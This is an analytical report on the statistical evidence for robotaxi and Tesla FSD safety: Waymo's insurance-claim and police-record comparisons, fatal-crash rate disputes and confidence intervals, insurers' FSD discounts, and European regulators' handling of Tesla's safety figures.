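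Both injury claims were still open when the study came out. The study counted them, which was the cautious choice because an insurer may close an open claim without paying. But some claims may not have been filed yet. Waymo's mileage figures imply that its cars had driven about 10 million driverless miles by the end of 2023, so at least 60 percent of the miles in the study were driven less than a year before it came out. People injured in these states generally have two years to sue. If two more injury claims were filed after the study, the reduction would be 85 percent instead of 92.

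The mileage for human drivers is less certain than Waymo's. An insurer knows how many cars it covers, but often can only estimate how far each one is driven. Chen and Shladover (2024) warned in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* that the first study's estimates of annual mileage might be inaccurate. Owners have a reason to report low mileage, because it can lower their premium, and underreporting would make human drivers look worse per mile than they are. But the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If people had driven 20 percent farther than Swiss Re assumed, Waymo's advantage in property damage claims would be 86 percent instead of 88.

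The study is now out of date, because its 25.3 million miles are only about 9 percent of the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Swiss Re and Waymo don't appear to have published a longer one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on how to price insurance for robotaxis, still cites these results as its claims evidence. An update would be valuable. At the study's claim rates, Waymo would by now have had about 21 injury claims, compared with about 279 for human drivers over the same distance, and the interval for the reduction would narrow to between 88 and 95 percent.

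### Who supplied the numbers

Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage, Swiss Re supplied the human data, and employees of both companies wrote the study. Swiss Re has a reason to get the answer right, because a reinsurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But it was Waymo's partner, so the study is better described as a joint product than as an outside audit.

Outsiders can download Waymo's crash list but not the insurers' claims files, so they can't repeat the insurance comparison, and even simple questions about it are hard to answer. The first study drew on more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles, or about 4.8 per million miles. The second study's records work out at about 2.5 per million, yet the human benchmark for property damage barely changed, from 3.26 to about 3.1. The two sets of records may well cover different places, in which case matching by ZIP code would explain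 the difference, but only someone with the files could confirm that.

Private settlements also complicate the comparison. The human count excludes crashes that drivers settle between themselves in cash. If Waymo pays for a scratched door without involving an insurer, its own bookkeeping determines whether the payment counts as a claim. But Waymo's crashes may be more likely than other people's to end in a claim, because few people would forgo payment from a large company as they might from a neighbor.

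Waymo's cameras, by contrast, could make its claims record look better than its driving. When two drivers blame each other, an insurer may split the cost between them, whereas Waymo can produce video of the crash. Even if video had prevented half of the property damage claims that Waymo would otherwise have faced, the reduction without video would still be 77 percent.

### Why insurers can rarely test FSD

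An insurer handling a Tesla crash knows the model, the damage and the cost, but usually not whether Full Self-Driving (FSD) was on or how many miles the owner drives with it. The Highway Loss Data Institute therefore mostly compares cars that have a system with cars that don't. Recamara (2026) explains in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* that most insurers set one price for the car and treat all its miles alike. According to research Recamara cites from the investment bank William Blair, insurers would need to assess individual models, systems and software versions to price the risk accurately.

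Premiums are a poor substitute for this information. Insuring a Tesla costs about $4,149 a year, compared with $2,513 for the average vehicle. Recamara attributes the gap mainly to expensive repairs, so it doesn't show that Teslas crash more often.

Lemonade, a New York insurer, prices FSD miles separately. In January 2026 it began offering Tesla owners in Arizona half price on every mile driven with FSD, and it has since added Oregon, Colorado and Indiana. With the owner's permission, the car sends Lemonade data showing which miles it drove on FSD. The discount applies only to the per-mile charge, and customers also pay a base rate that covers the car while it is parked. Someone who pays $60 a month plus 6 cents a mile, and drives 1,000 miles in a month entirely on FSD, would save 25 percent overall.

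At the launch, Reuters reported that Lemonade said it had data showing that FSD reduced accidents, and called the discount an endorsement of Elon Musk's safety claims. InsideEVs couldn't tell what data the insurer was relying on, but Lemonade's product page attributes the discount to "Tesla's safety data". Lemonade's blog post *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe* cites seven times fewer major and minor collisions. Those are Tesla's figures from November 2025, which compare airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. Because the discount is based on Tesla's data, it can't independently support Tesla's figures.

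In March 2017, the Ohio startup Root introduced an insurance discount for Teslas with Autopilot, which Fortune (2017) traced to NHTSA's finding that crash rates had dropped by almost 40 percent. Two years later, it became clear that this figure rested on mileage records with large gaps. The figure was no more reliable because an insurer had risked its own money on it.

Insurers may also cut prices to win customers. Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) described the product as an attempt to capitalize on interest in the technology. If the discount turns out to be too generous, Lemonade can end it.

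### The loss data that would settle more

Lemonade's claim payouts on FSD miles would be much better evidence than its prices. Insurers report a loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to pay claims. Lemonade's ratio for its whole car business was 70 percent in 2025, before the FSD product existed, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Insurtech Lemonade Reports Steady Q4 2025 Results, Moving Toward Profitability*. On its second-quarter 2026 earnings call, Lemonade (2026) reported 60 percent for the whole company, which also insures homes and pets. Neither number separates FSD miles from the rest, and Lemonade doesn't appear to have published one that does.

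Such a figure could show whether FSD reduces claims. Suppose each manual mile brings in 6 cents and costs 4.2 cents in claims, for a loss ratio of 70 percent. An FSD mile brings in 3 cents. If FSD halves the cost of claims, its loss ratio will also be 70 percent, but if FSD makes no difference, the ratio will be 140 percent. Lemonade would still have to separate highways from city streets and decide whether a crash three seconds after the driver took over counts as an FSD crash. It would also need enough FSD miles. At roughly three property damage claims per million miles, the benchmark rate in the Waymo study, 20 million FSD miles would produce about 60 claims if FSD had no effect and 30 if it halved them. Five thousand customers each driving 4,000 miles a year on FSD would provide enough data in a year.

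Tesla is better placed than Lemonade to publish this, because it runs its own insurance business and knows when FSD was on. Its discount has been much smaller, at up to 10 percent for customers who use FSD for more than half their miles, according to Carrier Management (2026).

Tesla's insurer may be dropping its separate FSD discount, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, cited by Reinsurance News, who point to recent filings. FSD would then lower the premium only by improving the customer's Safety Score, which tracks hard braking and other signs of risk. But Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* lists both a separate FSD discount and a benefit through the Safety Score, with a bigger reduction the more a customer drives with FSD on.

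The 10 percent discount isn't enough to conclude that Tesla's insurer doesn't believe Tesla's advertising, because Tesla limits the discount to certain coverages, and rivals' prices and state regulators also influence what an insurer charges. Lemonade's 50 percent discount should be read with the same caution.

### Claims beside police records

Waymo's property damage claims were 88 percent below the human rate, while IIHS found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. Most of the difference is probably because IIHS counted every crash involving a Waymo, regardless of fault, and a robotaxi can do less to prevent crashes in which someone else runs into it.

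A rough split of the IIHS figures supports this. Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes, or 0.20 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 crash involvements per million miles. In a typical two-car crash one driver is mainly to blame, so about half of those involvements, or 2.03, would be the driver's own fault. That gives

$$\text{at fault: }1-\frac{0.20}{2.03}\approx 90\%\qquad\qquad\text{not at fault: }1-\frac{1.08}{2.03}\approx 47\%$$

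The 90 percent is close to the 88 percent from insurance claims. The absolute rates also fit. Human drivers had about 3.1 property damage claims per million miles, more than the 2.03 at-fault crashes in police records, and Waymo had 0.36 claims compared with 0.20 such crashes. Both claim rates should be higher, because people claim for damage that the police never hear about. (With only 9 claims and 10 crashes on Waymo's side, the match is partly luck.)

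The agreement is useful because the two methods have different weaknesses. IIHS had to judge blame from Waymo's own crash narratives, whereas someone claiming damages from Waymo has good reason to dispute its account. Waymo's good video could be keeping claims low, but that can't explain why fewer of its crashes are serious enough to report to the police. Unreported human crashes are a problem for police data but matter less for claims.

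The two methods share some weaknesses. Nearly all the miles in the claims study are also among the 50 million that IIHS examined, so both mostly cover the same driving, and neither includes anything after 2024. Both also calculate rates using Waymo's own mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that such studies are possible only for companies that publish their mileage, which is why no similar pair of results exists for Tesla's robotaxis. If Waymo had overstated its mileage, both results would be too favorable. But its nine property damage claims would match the human rate only if the cars had driven 2.9 million miles instead of 25.3 million.

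## What a small number of deaths can show

The comparisons of Waymo with police records and insurance claims deal almost entirely with crashes that everyone survived. But more than 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and many people who ask whether a robotaxi is safe want to know how likely it is to kill someone. By September 2025, Waymo's taxis had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million driverless miles. In January 2026, two articles drew opposite conclusions from this record.

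### The dispute of January 2026

Zipper's Bloomberg article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) argued that the evidence was too limited to settle the question either way. Its best argument is that fatal crashes are too rare for 127 million miles of driving to show much. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, told Zipper that the company didn't yet have enough mileage to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

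Zipper also questioned who had produced the evidence. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transportation research center, hadn't seen any unbiased, transparent analysis of the safety of self-driving cars. Safer cars could still cause more crashes if they led people to travel more. In Zipper's example, cars that are 20 percent safer but increase total driving by 30 percent would raise the number of crashes by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

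The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Zipper had used uncertainty about deaths to cast doubt on crashes in general. Zipper's summary was that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one. Crashes are common enough to measure, and Waymo has far fewer of them. The reply also objected to treating all robotaxis alike, since a city has to decide about one company at a time. (The pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, with a safety driver behind the wheel, as NBC Bay Area recalled, is no evidence about Waymo.)

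On the raw data, The Argument pointed out that anyone can download Waymo's crash list. It asked Timothy Lee of the publication Understanding AI, which regularly checks Waymo's reports and has found errors in them, whether the company was holding anything back. Lee couldn't think of anything obvious that was missing from the crash statistics. (A footnote in the reply discloses that its author's wife works at Google, which has the same parent company as Waymo.)

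Liu's complaint was still reasonable at the time, because the main studies behind Waymo's claim came from Waymo and its insurance partner, Swiss Re. Lee agreed that outside research would be more credible and said nobody had done any. IIHS published its own study six months later, which also favored Waymo. The Argument was therefore right about crashes, but the dispute about deaths is harder to settle.

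### Three ways to count a death

Waymo's first fatal crash happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of cars, including a Waymo, waiting at a traffic light. A passenger in one of the other cars died. The second happened in Tempe that September. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), an empty Waymo was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit and killed the motorcyclist, and its driver fled.

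Zipper divided Waymo's miles by the deaths, a method that Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, called "the most accurate measure of safety that we have". The result was one death per 63.5 million miles for Waymo, compared with one per about 80 million for American drivers overall, so Waymo looks worse than average.

The Argument showed with a simple example that the two figures count different things. Two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person. Together they drove 200,000 miles for one death, but each car drove only 100,000 miles before a fatal crash. If one of the cars is a robotaxi and its company counts only the robotaxi's miles, the robotaxi seems twice as deadly as the average of the two, although both cars have the same record.

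Zipper's figure for Waymo counts involvements in fatal crashes, while the human figure of one per 80 million miles counts deaths. The Argument estimated that human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles. Koopman prefers to divide each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. This assigns Waymo a seventh of the death in San Francisco, where seven cars crashed, and a third of the death in Tempe, for a total of 0.47 deaths. The shares for all vehicles add up to the actual number of deaths, so Waymo's result can be compared with the human figure of one death per 80 million miles.

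| What is compared | Waymo, miles per event | US drivers, miles per event | Waymo's rate relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's involvements with human deaths | 63.5 million | 80 million | 1.26 |
| Involvements on both sides | 63.5 million | 56 million | 0.88 |
| Shared deaths on both sides | 270 million | 80 million | 0.30 |

Waymo looks 26 percent worse than human drivers with mixed units, and 12 or 70 percent better with matching ones.

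Both matched methods have drawbacks. The fractional count gives a stationary car in a pile-up the same share as the car that caused it. Waymo objects that it also gives more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. Waymo prefers to count involvements, but that method treats a car at the edge of a seven-car crash as fully involved in a death.

Each article also had to correct its figure for the human death rate. Americans have about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 79 million. Zipper originally gave 123 million miles per death, which made Waymo's rate look almost twice as high as the human one. Bloomberg corrected the figure on January 20. The Argument, which had suspected that Zipper took the wrong reciprocal, first gave the rate as 1.26 deaths per 100,000 miles, a thousand times too high.

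### How uncertain two events are

Even with matching units, two events are too few to show much. The standard model for rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If a fleet would have λ events on average, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

Over 127 million miles, average American drivers would be involved in about 2.3 fatal crashes (127/56). The formula gives a 10 percent chance of none and a 60 percent chance of two or fewer. Waymo's record is therefore what one would expect from average drivers.

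A count of two could also come from a much better or a much worse fleet. The usual 95 percent interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2. At an average of 0.24, two or more events would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, and at 7.2, two or fewer would be just as rare. Dividing both ends by 2.3, the count expected at the human rate, puts Waymo's true rate between about a tenth of the human rate and three times the human rate. The difference between the two matched counts, 0.88 and 0.30, is small compared with that range. One more pile-up would have turned Waymo's 12 percent advantage in involvements into a 32 percent disadvantage.

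### How many miles it would take

If a fleet's expected number of fatal crashes is λ, the chance that it has none is $e^{-\lambda}$, which drops to 5 percent when λ is 3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below one per 80 million miles, a fleet must drive 3 × 80 million, or 240 million, miles without a death. To show that its involvement rate is below one per 56 million miles, it must drive 3 × 56 million, or 168 million, miles without an involvement.

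In January 2026, deaths alone could not show whether Waymo was safer than human drivers. Its cars had driven 127 million miles, too few for the death count to show that they were safer, even if the speeding driver in San Francisco and the motorcyclist in Tempe had missed them.

Koopman had used the same rule earlier, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. At about 5 miles a ride, Waymo would have taken more than 20 years to drive the 300 million miles needed to show a rate below one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo has since grown, and it drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026.

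The best-known estimate of the distance needed comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Zipper cites its 2016 conclusion that proving self-driving cars safe would take hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. The range is wide because the distance depends on how much safer the cars are. Autonomous Vehicle International gives RAND's baseline for human drivers as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower than that.

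A fleet that does have deaths needs to drive much farther. If its true death rate is a fraction *x* below the human rate, a rough formula for the distance at which the difference becomes statistically clear is

$$\text{miles}\approx 80\text{ million}\times\left(\frac{1.96}{x}\right)^2$$

| True reduction in deaths | Deaths expected from human drivers | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 480 million |
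| 50% | 15 | 1.2 billion |
| 20% | 96 | 7.7 billion |
| 10% | 384 | 31 billion |
| 5% | 1,537 | 123 billion |

Even at these distances, the fleet has only about an even chance of passing the test, because chance can raise or lower its count. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles, a figure Zipper also cites. By this formula, that would be enough to detect a reduction of about 40 percent.

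The 10 percent row matters for policy because RAND argued in 2017 that a 10 percent improvement over human drivers could justify deploying self-driving cars early, provided they kept getting better. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, confirming an improvement that small from death counts would take about 150 years, so regulators who want to follow RAND's advice will have to rely on other evidence.

### The record since January

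The figures Waymo published on September 24, 2026, cover 271.3 million miles through June, more than twice the distance that Zipper and The Argument argued over. No further fatal Waymo crash in the five areas covered by the figures seems to have made the news. Average drivers would have been involved in 4.8 fatal crashes over that distance, compared with Waymo's two. The best estimate is now that Waymo has 59 percent fewer such crashes than average drivers, but the interval still runs from 95 percent fewer to 49 percent more. Average drivers would have two or fewer over the same distance about 14 percent of the time.

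On the night of August 7, a man died in Dallas after an SUV hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*; CBS News, 2026, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*). *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) gives more detail. Waymo said its empty car was going about 24 mph when it detected the man about 150 feet ahead and began to slow down. The SUV, traveling at about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, threw him about 30 feet. The Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph when he struck its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault.

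Waymo's published mileage doesn't include Dallas, so counting this death without the miles driven there makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should. At the pace of the first half of the year, Waymo's mileage in the five listed areas would have reached about 290 million by the time of this death. Average drivers would have had 5.2 involvements over that distance. Waymo's three would be 42 percent fewer, with an interval from 88 percent fewer to 69 percent more. Koopman's fractional count would rise from 0.47 to 0.97 if half of this death were assigned to the SUV and half to the Waymo.

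The answer on deaths hasn't changed since January. Waymo would have to reach about 490 million miles without being involved in another fatal crash to show, from involvement alone, that it does better than the national average. At its early 2026 pace, it would get there in the summer of 2027, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. Koopman expects it will be years before anyone knows the net effect of robotaxis at scale, and that people will judge them one incident at a time until then.

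### Deaths that a robotaxi didn't cause

In all three crashes, someone else set off the events that led to the death. Excluding such crashes would reduce Waymo's count to zero, but they would then have to be excluded from the human benchmark too.

Deaths can be split roughly by who caused them, assuming one driver caused each. Over 271.3 million miles, average drivers would then cause 3.4 deaths and be the other party in about 1.4 more. Waymo caused none and was the other party in two. Average drivers would have only a 3.4 percent chance of causing none over that distance, so by this count Waymo just passes the 95 percent test.

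This result is too fragile to rely on. Pedestrians and cyclists cause some fatal crashes themselves, and one driver can kill several people at once, so the number of fatal crashes that average drivers would cause is probably below 3.4. If it is below 3.0, Waymo fails the test.

The count also depends on who assigns blame. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes so abruptly that human drivers keep running into it. The robotaxi would not be at fault in any of these crashes, but its passengers could be twice as likely to get hurt. Nothing suggests that this happened in Tempe, but the published account of why the car had slowed came from a Waymo spokesperson.

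### From injuries to deaths

Because there are so few deaths to study, The Argument looks at more common outcomes. Waymo has had about 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 437 expected from human drivers. It has also had far fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would. The reasoning is that if its cars seldom hit anyone hard enough to injure them, they will seldom kill anyone. Researchers routinely use common outcomes in place of rare ones.

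There is a good causal reason to expect this. Waymo notes that speeding, drunk or distracted driving and unbelted passengers are the leading factors in fatal crashes, and its software doesn't drive drunk or get distracted by a phone. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is helpful evidence about deaths specifically, though it comes from Waymo's own simulations.

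But the size of the reduction may not carry over to deaths. Waymo's figure of 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death is based on three crashes, compared with 58 expected. Its city figures imply that one was in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, and two were in the San Francisco Bay Area. By Waymo's definition, both of its fatal crashes should be among the three, unless it couldn't get the police reports in time. Among human drivers, only about one in twelve such crashes would be fatal, judging by the national rate of 4.8 fatal crashes over the same distance.

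If Waymo's involvements in fatal crashes had also fallen by 95 percent, the expected number by June would have been 0.25, and the chance of two or more would have been 3 percent. The two deaths fit better with a smaller reduction, which is plausible because a car waiting at a red light can do little about a speeding driver behind it, however good its software is.

If Waymo caused no deaths but was involved in fatal crashes caused by others as often as other drivers are, its fatal crash involvements would fall by about 70 percent. That would mean about 1.4 involvements by June, close to the actual two, though with so few events the match is partly luck.

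Zipper criticized Waymo for combining deaths with serious injuries. Waymo's reason for combining them is sound, because an injury count that left out deaths would make a car look safer if it killed people instead of injuring them. Still, Waymo could easily publish the number of fatal crashes next to the combined figure.

Waymo's cars therefore very probably cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers do, as The Argument inferred, but nobody can yet say that they are involved in 95 percent fewer.

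### Empty cars, seat belts and slower roads

Koopman told Zipper that robotaxis should do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, regardless of how well they drive, because they carry fewer people. In his example, a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one passenger the other half, for an average of 0.5 people. An ordinary taxi carries only its driver half the time and a driver and one passenger the other half, for an average of 1.5.

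Empty seats seem to explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage in crashes overall, but the objection is stronger for deaths. Suppose half of the deaths in the human benchmark are people in the vehicle being counted, and Waymo carries a third as many people. The fair benchmark through June would then drop by a third, from 4.8 involvements to 3.2, and Waymo's two would look less impressive.

Liu suspects that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier than similar crashes in other cars because passengers may not wear seat belts. Waymo requires them, but passengers don't always comply. In a collision in Austin in February 2026, two of the four people in a Waymo weren't wearing theirs, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the federal filing. So far the injury data don't show the effect Liu suspects. Waymo has had about one serious or fatal crash for every 27 airbag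 crashes, compared with about one for every 8 in the human benchmark. But these figures include people outside the car, so they can't rule out a problem with seat belts.

Liu also said it was unfair to compare Waymo's driving, which is mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, with human driving on faster roads. The Argument replied that city streets make the comparison harder for Waymo, because San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average. The Argument is right about injury crashes, and the local benchmarks already exclude freeways.

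For deaths, Liu has a point. The figures of 80 million and 56 million miles cover all American roads, including rural highways. A city can have many injuries per mile but few deaths because its traffic is slow. Koopman (2024) noted in a talk that the death rate per mile varies 3.4-fold between states. If the national average is near the middle of that range, the 2.3 involvements expected over 127 million miles could be from 1.2 to 4.2, depending on the state. Waymo says it has published benchmarks for fatal crashes and will use them once it has enough miles.

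### New software, old miles

These calculations combine Waymo's miles as if a single driver had driven them all, but Waymo keeps changing the software. Koopman told Zipper that an update could turn the car into "a death machine" by next Tuesday, and suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings suggested that a flawed update might be the cause.

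Waymo replies that it tests every major update before release. It also argues that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that recent driving makes up most of the total anyway. More than half of the 271.3 million miles were driven after September 2025.

Restarting the mileage count with each software version would make it impossible to get an answer about deaths. Each version would have to drive 168 million miles without being involved in a fatal crash. That would take about ten months at the pace of early 2026, and Waymo updates its software more often than that. Restarting the count would also make it easier to pick a convenient starting point. From October 2025 to June 2026, Waymo drove 144 million miles in its five listed areas, apparently without a fatal crash. That record looks good partly because the period starts just after one death and ends just before another.

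Airbag crashes are common enough that checking each software version separately is practical. Waymo drives nearly 4 million miles a week, and human drivers would have about six airbag crashes over that distance. If a new version matches Waymo's record so far, about a week of driving across the whole fleet should be enough to show that it beats human drivers on this measure. Waymo could publish these figures for each major release without losing much precision.

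That wouldn't fully answer Koopman, because it takes longer to detect that safety has worsened. If an update doubled Waymo's rate of airbag crashes, the fleet would need to drive about 20 million miles, which would take more than five weeks, before the increase could be clearly distinguished from chance. A flaw that affected only rare situations, such as encounters with stopped school buses, might never show up in the overall rate.

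## What companies and regulators did with the findings

So far, few changes can be traced to the checks that journalists and researchers have published. Tesla has revised its statistics, altered FSD for Europe and lost a case over its marketing in California, but these all have other likely causes. The clearest result of a news investigation is a letter from two US senators, and the agency that received it doesn't appear to have adopted anything they asked for.

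### Tesla's new figures and Waymo's challenge

At a TechCrunch conference on October 27, 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, which companies were making roads safer. Mawakana said she didn't know, "because they're not telling us what's happening with their fleets", as O'Kane reported in *Robotaxi companies must do more to prove safety, Waymo co-CEO says* (2025). Waymo lists its crashes on a public website, and Mawakana encouraged other companies to be as open, according to The Independent.

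Tesla published its first separate crash figures for FSD, along with its definitions, within three weeks of Waymo's statement. Tesla had probably started the work before then, because Elon Musk showed shareholders a chart based on the new method on November 6. That was ten days after the statement, which is very little time to sort a year of collisions by road type.

Tesla's new method also addressed the much older criticism about highway driving. The company improved its comparison by leaving Autopilot out and giving separate figures for highways and other roads, and its claim fell from ten times safer to seven times safer.

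But Tesla's new figures covered only the cars it sells, while Mawakana was talking about companies that want to run cars without drivers. Tesla's robotaxis had been on the road for five months by then. In July 2026, IIHS wrote that Waymo was still the only company to volunteer its driverless mileage. (Waymo had little to lose by asking, since its own record was good and already public.)

Tesla kept comparing its airbag crashes with other people's tow-away crashes even after Reuters exposed the mismatch in May 2026. By November it was claiming nine times fewer major collisions. Reuters also noted that Tesla doesn't seek peer review and keeps the crash data behind its figures secret.

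Tesla has since released the narratives of its robotaxi crashes and the dossier it prepared for European regulators. It still withholds the narrative and software version for nearly every crash it reports to NHTSA involving the cars it sells. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covered three more deaths, but public records at the time still didn't show which of the two systems had been on.

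### The statistics Tesla sent to Europe

Reuters used public-records requests to get European regulators' correspondence about Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (Reuters, May 2026) reports that officials in the Netherlands and four Nordic countries had raised concerns about speeding, icy roads and drivers who get around the features meant to stop phone use. A Swedish official asked whether the name "Full Self-Driving" might mislead buyers. Some emails were complimentary, including one from a Danish regulator who thought the cars had done very well in Copenhagen's rush hour.

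The second investigation, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026), appeared on June 15 and dealt with Tesla's statistics. In November 2024, Tesla wrote to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, that "increased usage" of FSD "leads to safer roads", and linked to its safety report. RDW approved FSD for the Netherlands on April 10, 2026. Soon afterwards, Tesla policy manager Ivan Komusanac sent Swedish regulators slides containing the sevenfold claim and asked for a similar approval.

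The slides also said that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries. Tesla presents these elsewhere as yearly figures for the United States. Researchers told Reuters that the numbers assume every American vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, is replaced by a Tesla on FSD, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. With roughly 40,000 road deaths a year, those assumptions give

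$$40{,}000\times\left(1-\frac{1}{7}\right)\approx 34{,}000$$

which is close to Tesla's figure. Correcting only the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes, which reduces the sevenfold advantage to about 2.2-fold, would lower the result to about 22,000.

Even 22,000 far overstates what FSD could do. A motorcyclist who switched to any modern car would be much safer, with or without FSD. The calculation also assumes that deaths fall in proportion to major collisions, although Tesla's collision count can miss a crash that kills a pedestrian. Tesla's roughly three million cars in the United States are only about one percent of the vehicles on the road there. The 32,000 figure is best read as the sevenfold claim applied to the national death toll, so it provides no additional evidence.

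It's hard to tell whether the statistics influenced anyone. Anders Eriksson, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, told Reuters that regulators there "look beyond headline figures". In Norway, Tesla owners wrote in to quote the safety report, and road official Stein-Helge Mundal replied that the figures were "self-produced" and hard to reconcile with official accident statistics.

Greece is the most likely exception. A regulator there explained the country's plan to approve FSD by citing data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a very significant drop in accidents. The Greek transport ministry wouldn't say whether the data came from Tesla, though few other sources would fit that description.

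### What the Dutch regulator says it relied on

RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and does its own tests, but it didn't say whether it had assessed Tesla's American figures. The Dutch transport minister answered questions in parliament the day after the Reuters story, and RDW then published its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

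By that account, RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment. It carried out over 1,000 test runs, and testing on tracks and public roads took more than 3,000 hours. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe to data from recent Teslas without FSD. RDW's own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

Tests like these can show how a car handles a roundabout or whether it detects that the driver has looked away, but they can't establish a crash rate, because 1.8 million kilometres is too short a distance to expect even one major collision. RDW's conclusion is more modest than Tesla's advertising. It says FSD is "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems" and credits the strict monitoring of the driver.

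RDW's account seems to conflict with Tesla's. Tesla says it spent months auditing its collision data, most of it American, with RDW, and that the resulting dossier was key evidence for the approval. Both accounts could be true if RDW meant the figures on Tesla's public website when it referred to "external statistics." RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, had told Reuters in April, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." RDW could resolve the discrepancy by publishing its assessment, but it says the law limits what it can disclose because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information.

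The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, wrote in a letter to ministers that no public evidence supported RDW's statement that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. ETSC spokesperson Dudley Curtis told Reuters that Tesla should give its data to a university for independent verification.

RDW now gets monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual yearly ones. In its June explanation, RDW said nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads since the approval "without any relevant incidents", but it didn't define a relevant incident.

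In September, Tesla reported 12 collisions with FSD in five European countries between April and August, in data covering more than 100 million kilometres, according to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. If all of that distance was driven on FSD, a rough estimate for 24 million kilometres would be three collisions, with about a 6 percent chance of none. Either the Dutch drivers were lucky or RDW doesn't count every collision as relevant.

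Tesla said that its manually driven cars in the same countries had 4.1 times as many collisions for the distance driven as its cars using FSD. This comparison avoids the mismatch that Reuters had criticized, though drivers still chose when to use FSD. There were only 12 collisions on FSD, so even if chance were the only source of error, the true ratio could be between about 2.3 and 7.9.

### The vote on December 15

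The Dutch approval is provisional and was granted outside the normal rules because FSD doesn't fully comply with the UN regulation on driver assistance. Other EU countries can recognize it individually, and Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that twelve had done so by early December, most recently Italy. EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

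A committee of national representatives has discussed FSD at two meetings without voting. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee's next meeting has moved from December 1 to December 15. The committee may vote that day, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

Support among the large countries has grown. Germany's transport minister backed quick approval in October, as Stan reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026). On December 4, Reuters reported that France would also support approval, in *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026). Together with Italy, these countries have about 47 percent of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

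Tesla has made concessions. It now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Drivers can let the car exceed the speed limit by at most 10 percent, down from 50 percent, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts. Drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. The European Commission has written that everyone involved still considers further technical changes necessary.

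These changes respond to issues that regulators had been emailing each other about since at least January, months before Reuters examined the statistics. None of the changes concerns the crash figures. The emails therefore explain the concessions much better than the Reuters investigation does.

Correcting the American figures might not have settled much in Europe. Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* points out that the version of FSD that RDW approved is not identical to the American one. This difference makes the American crash record weaker evidence about the European system, whether the record looks good or bad.

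### The referral and the senators' letter

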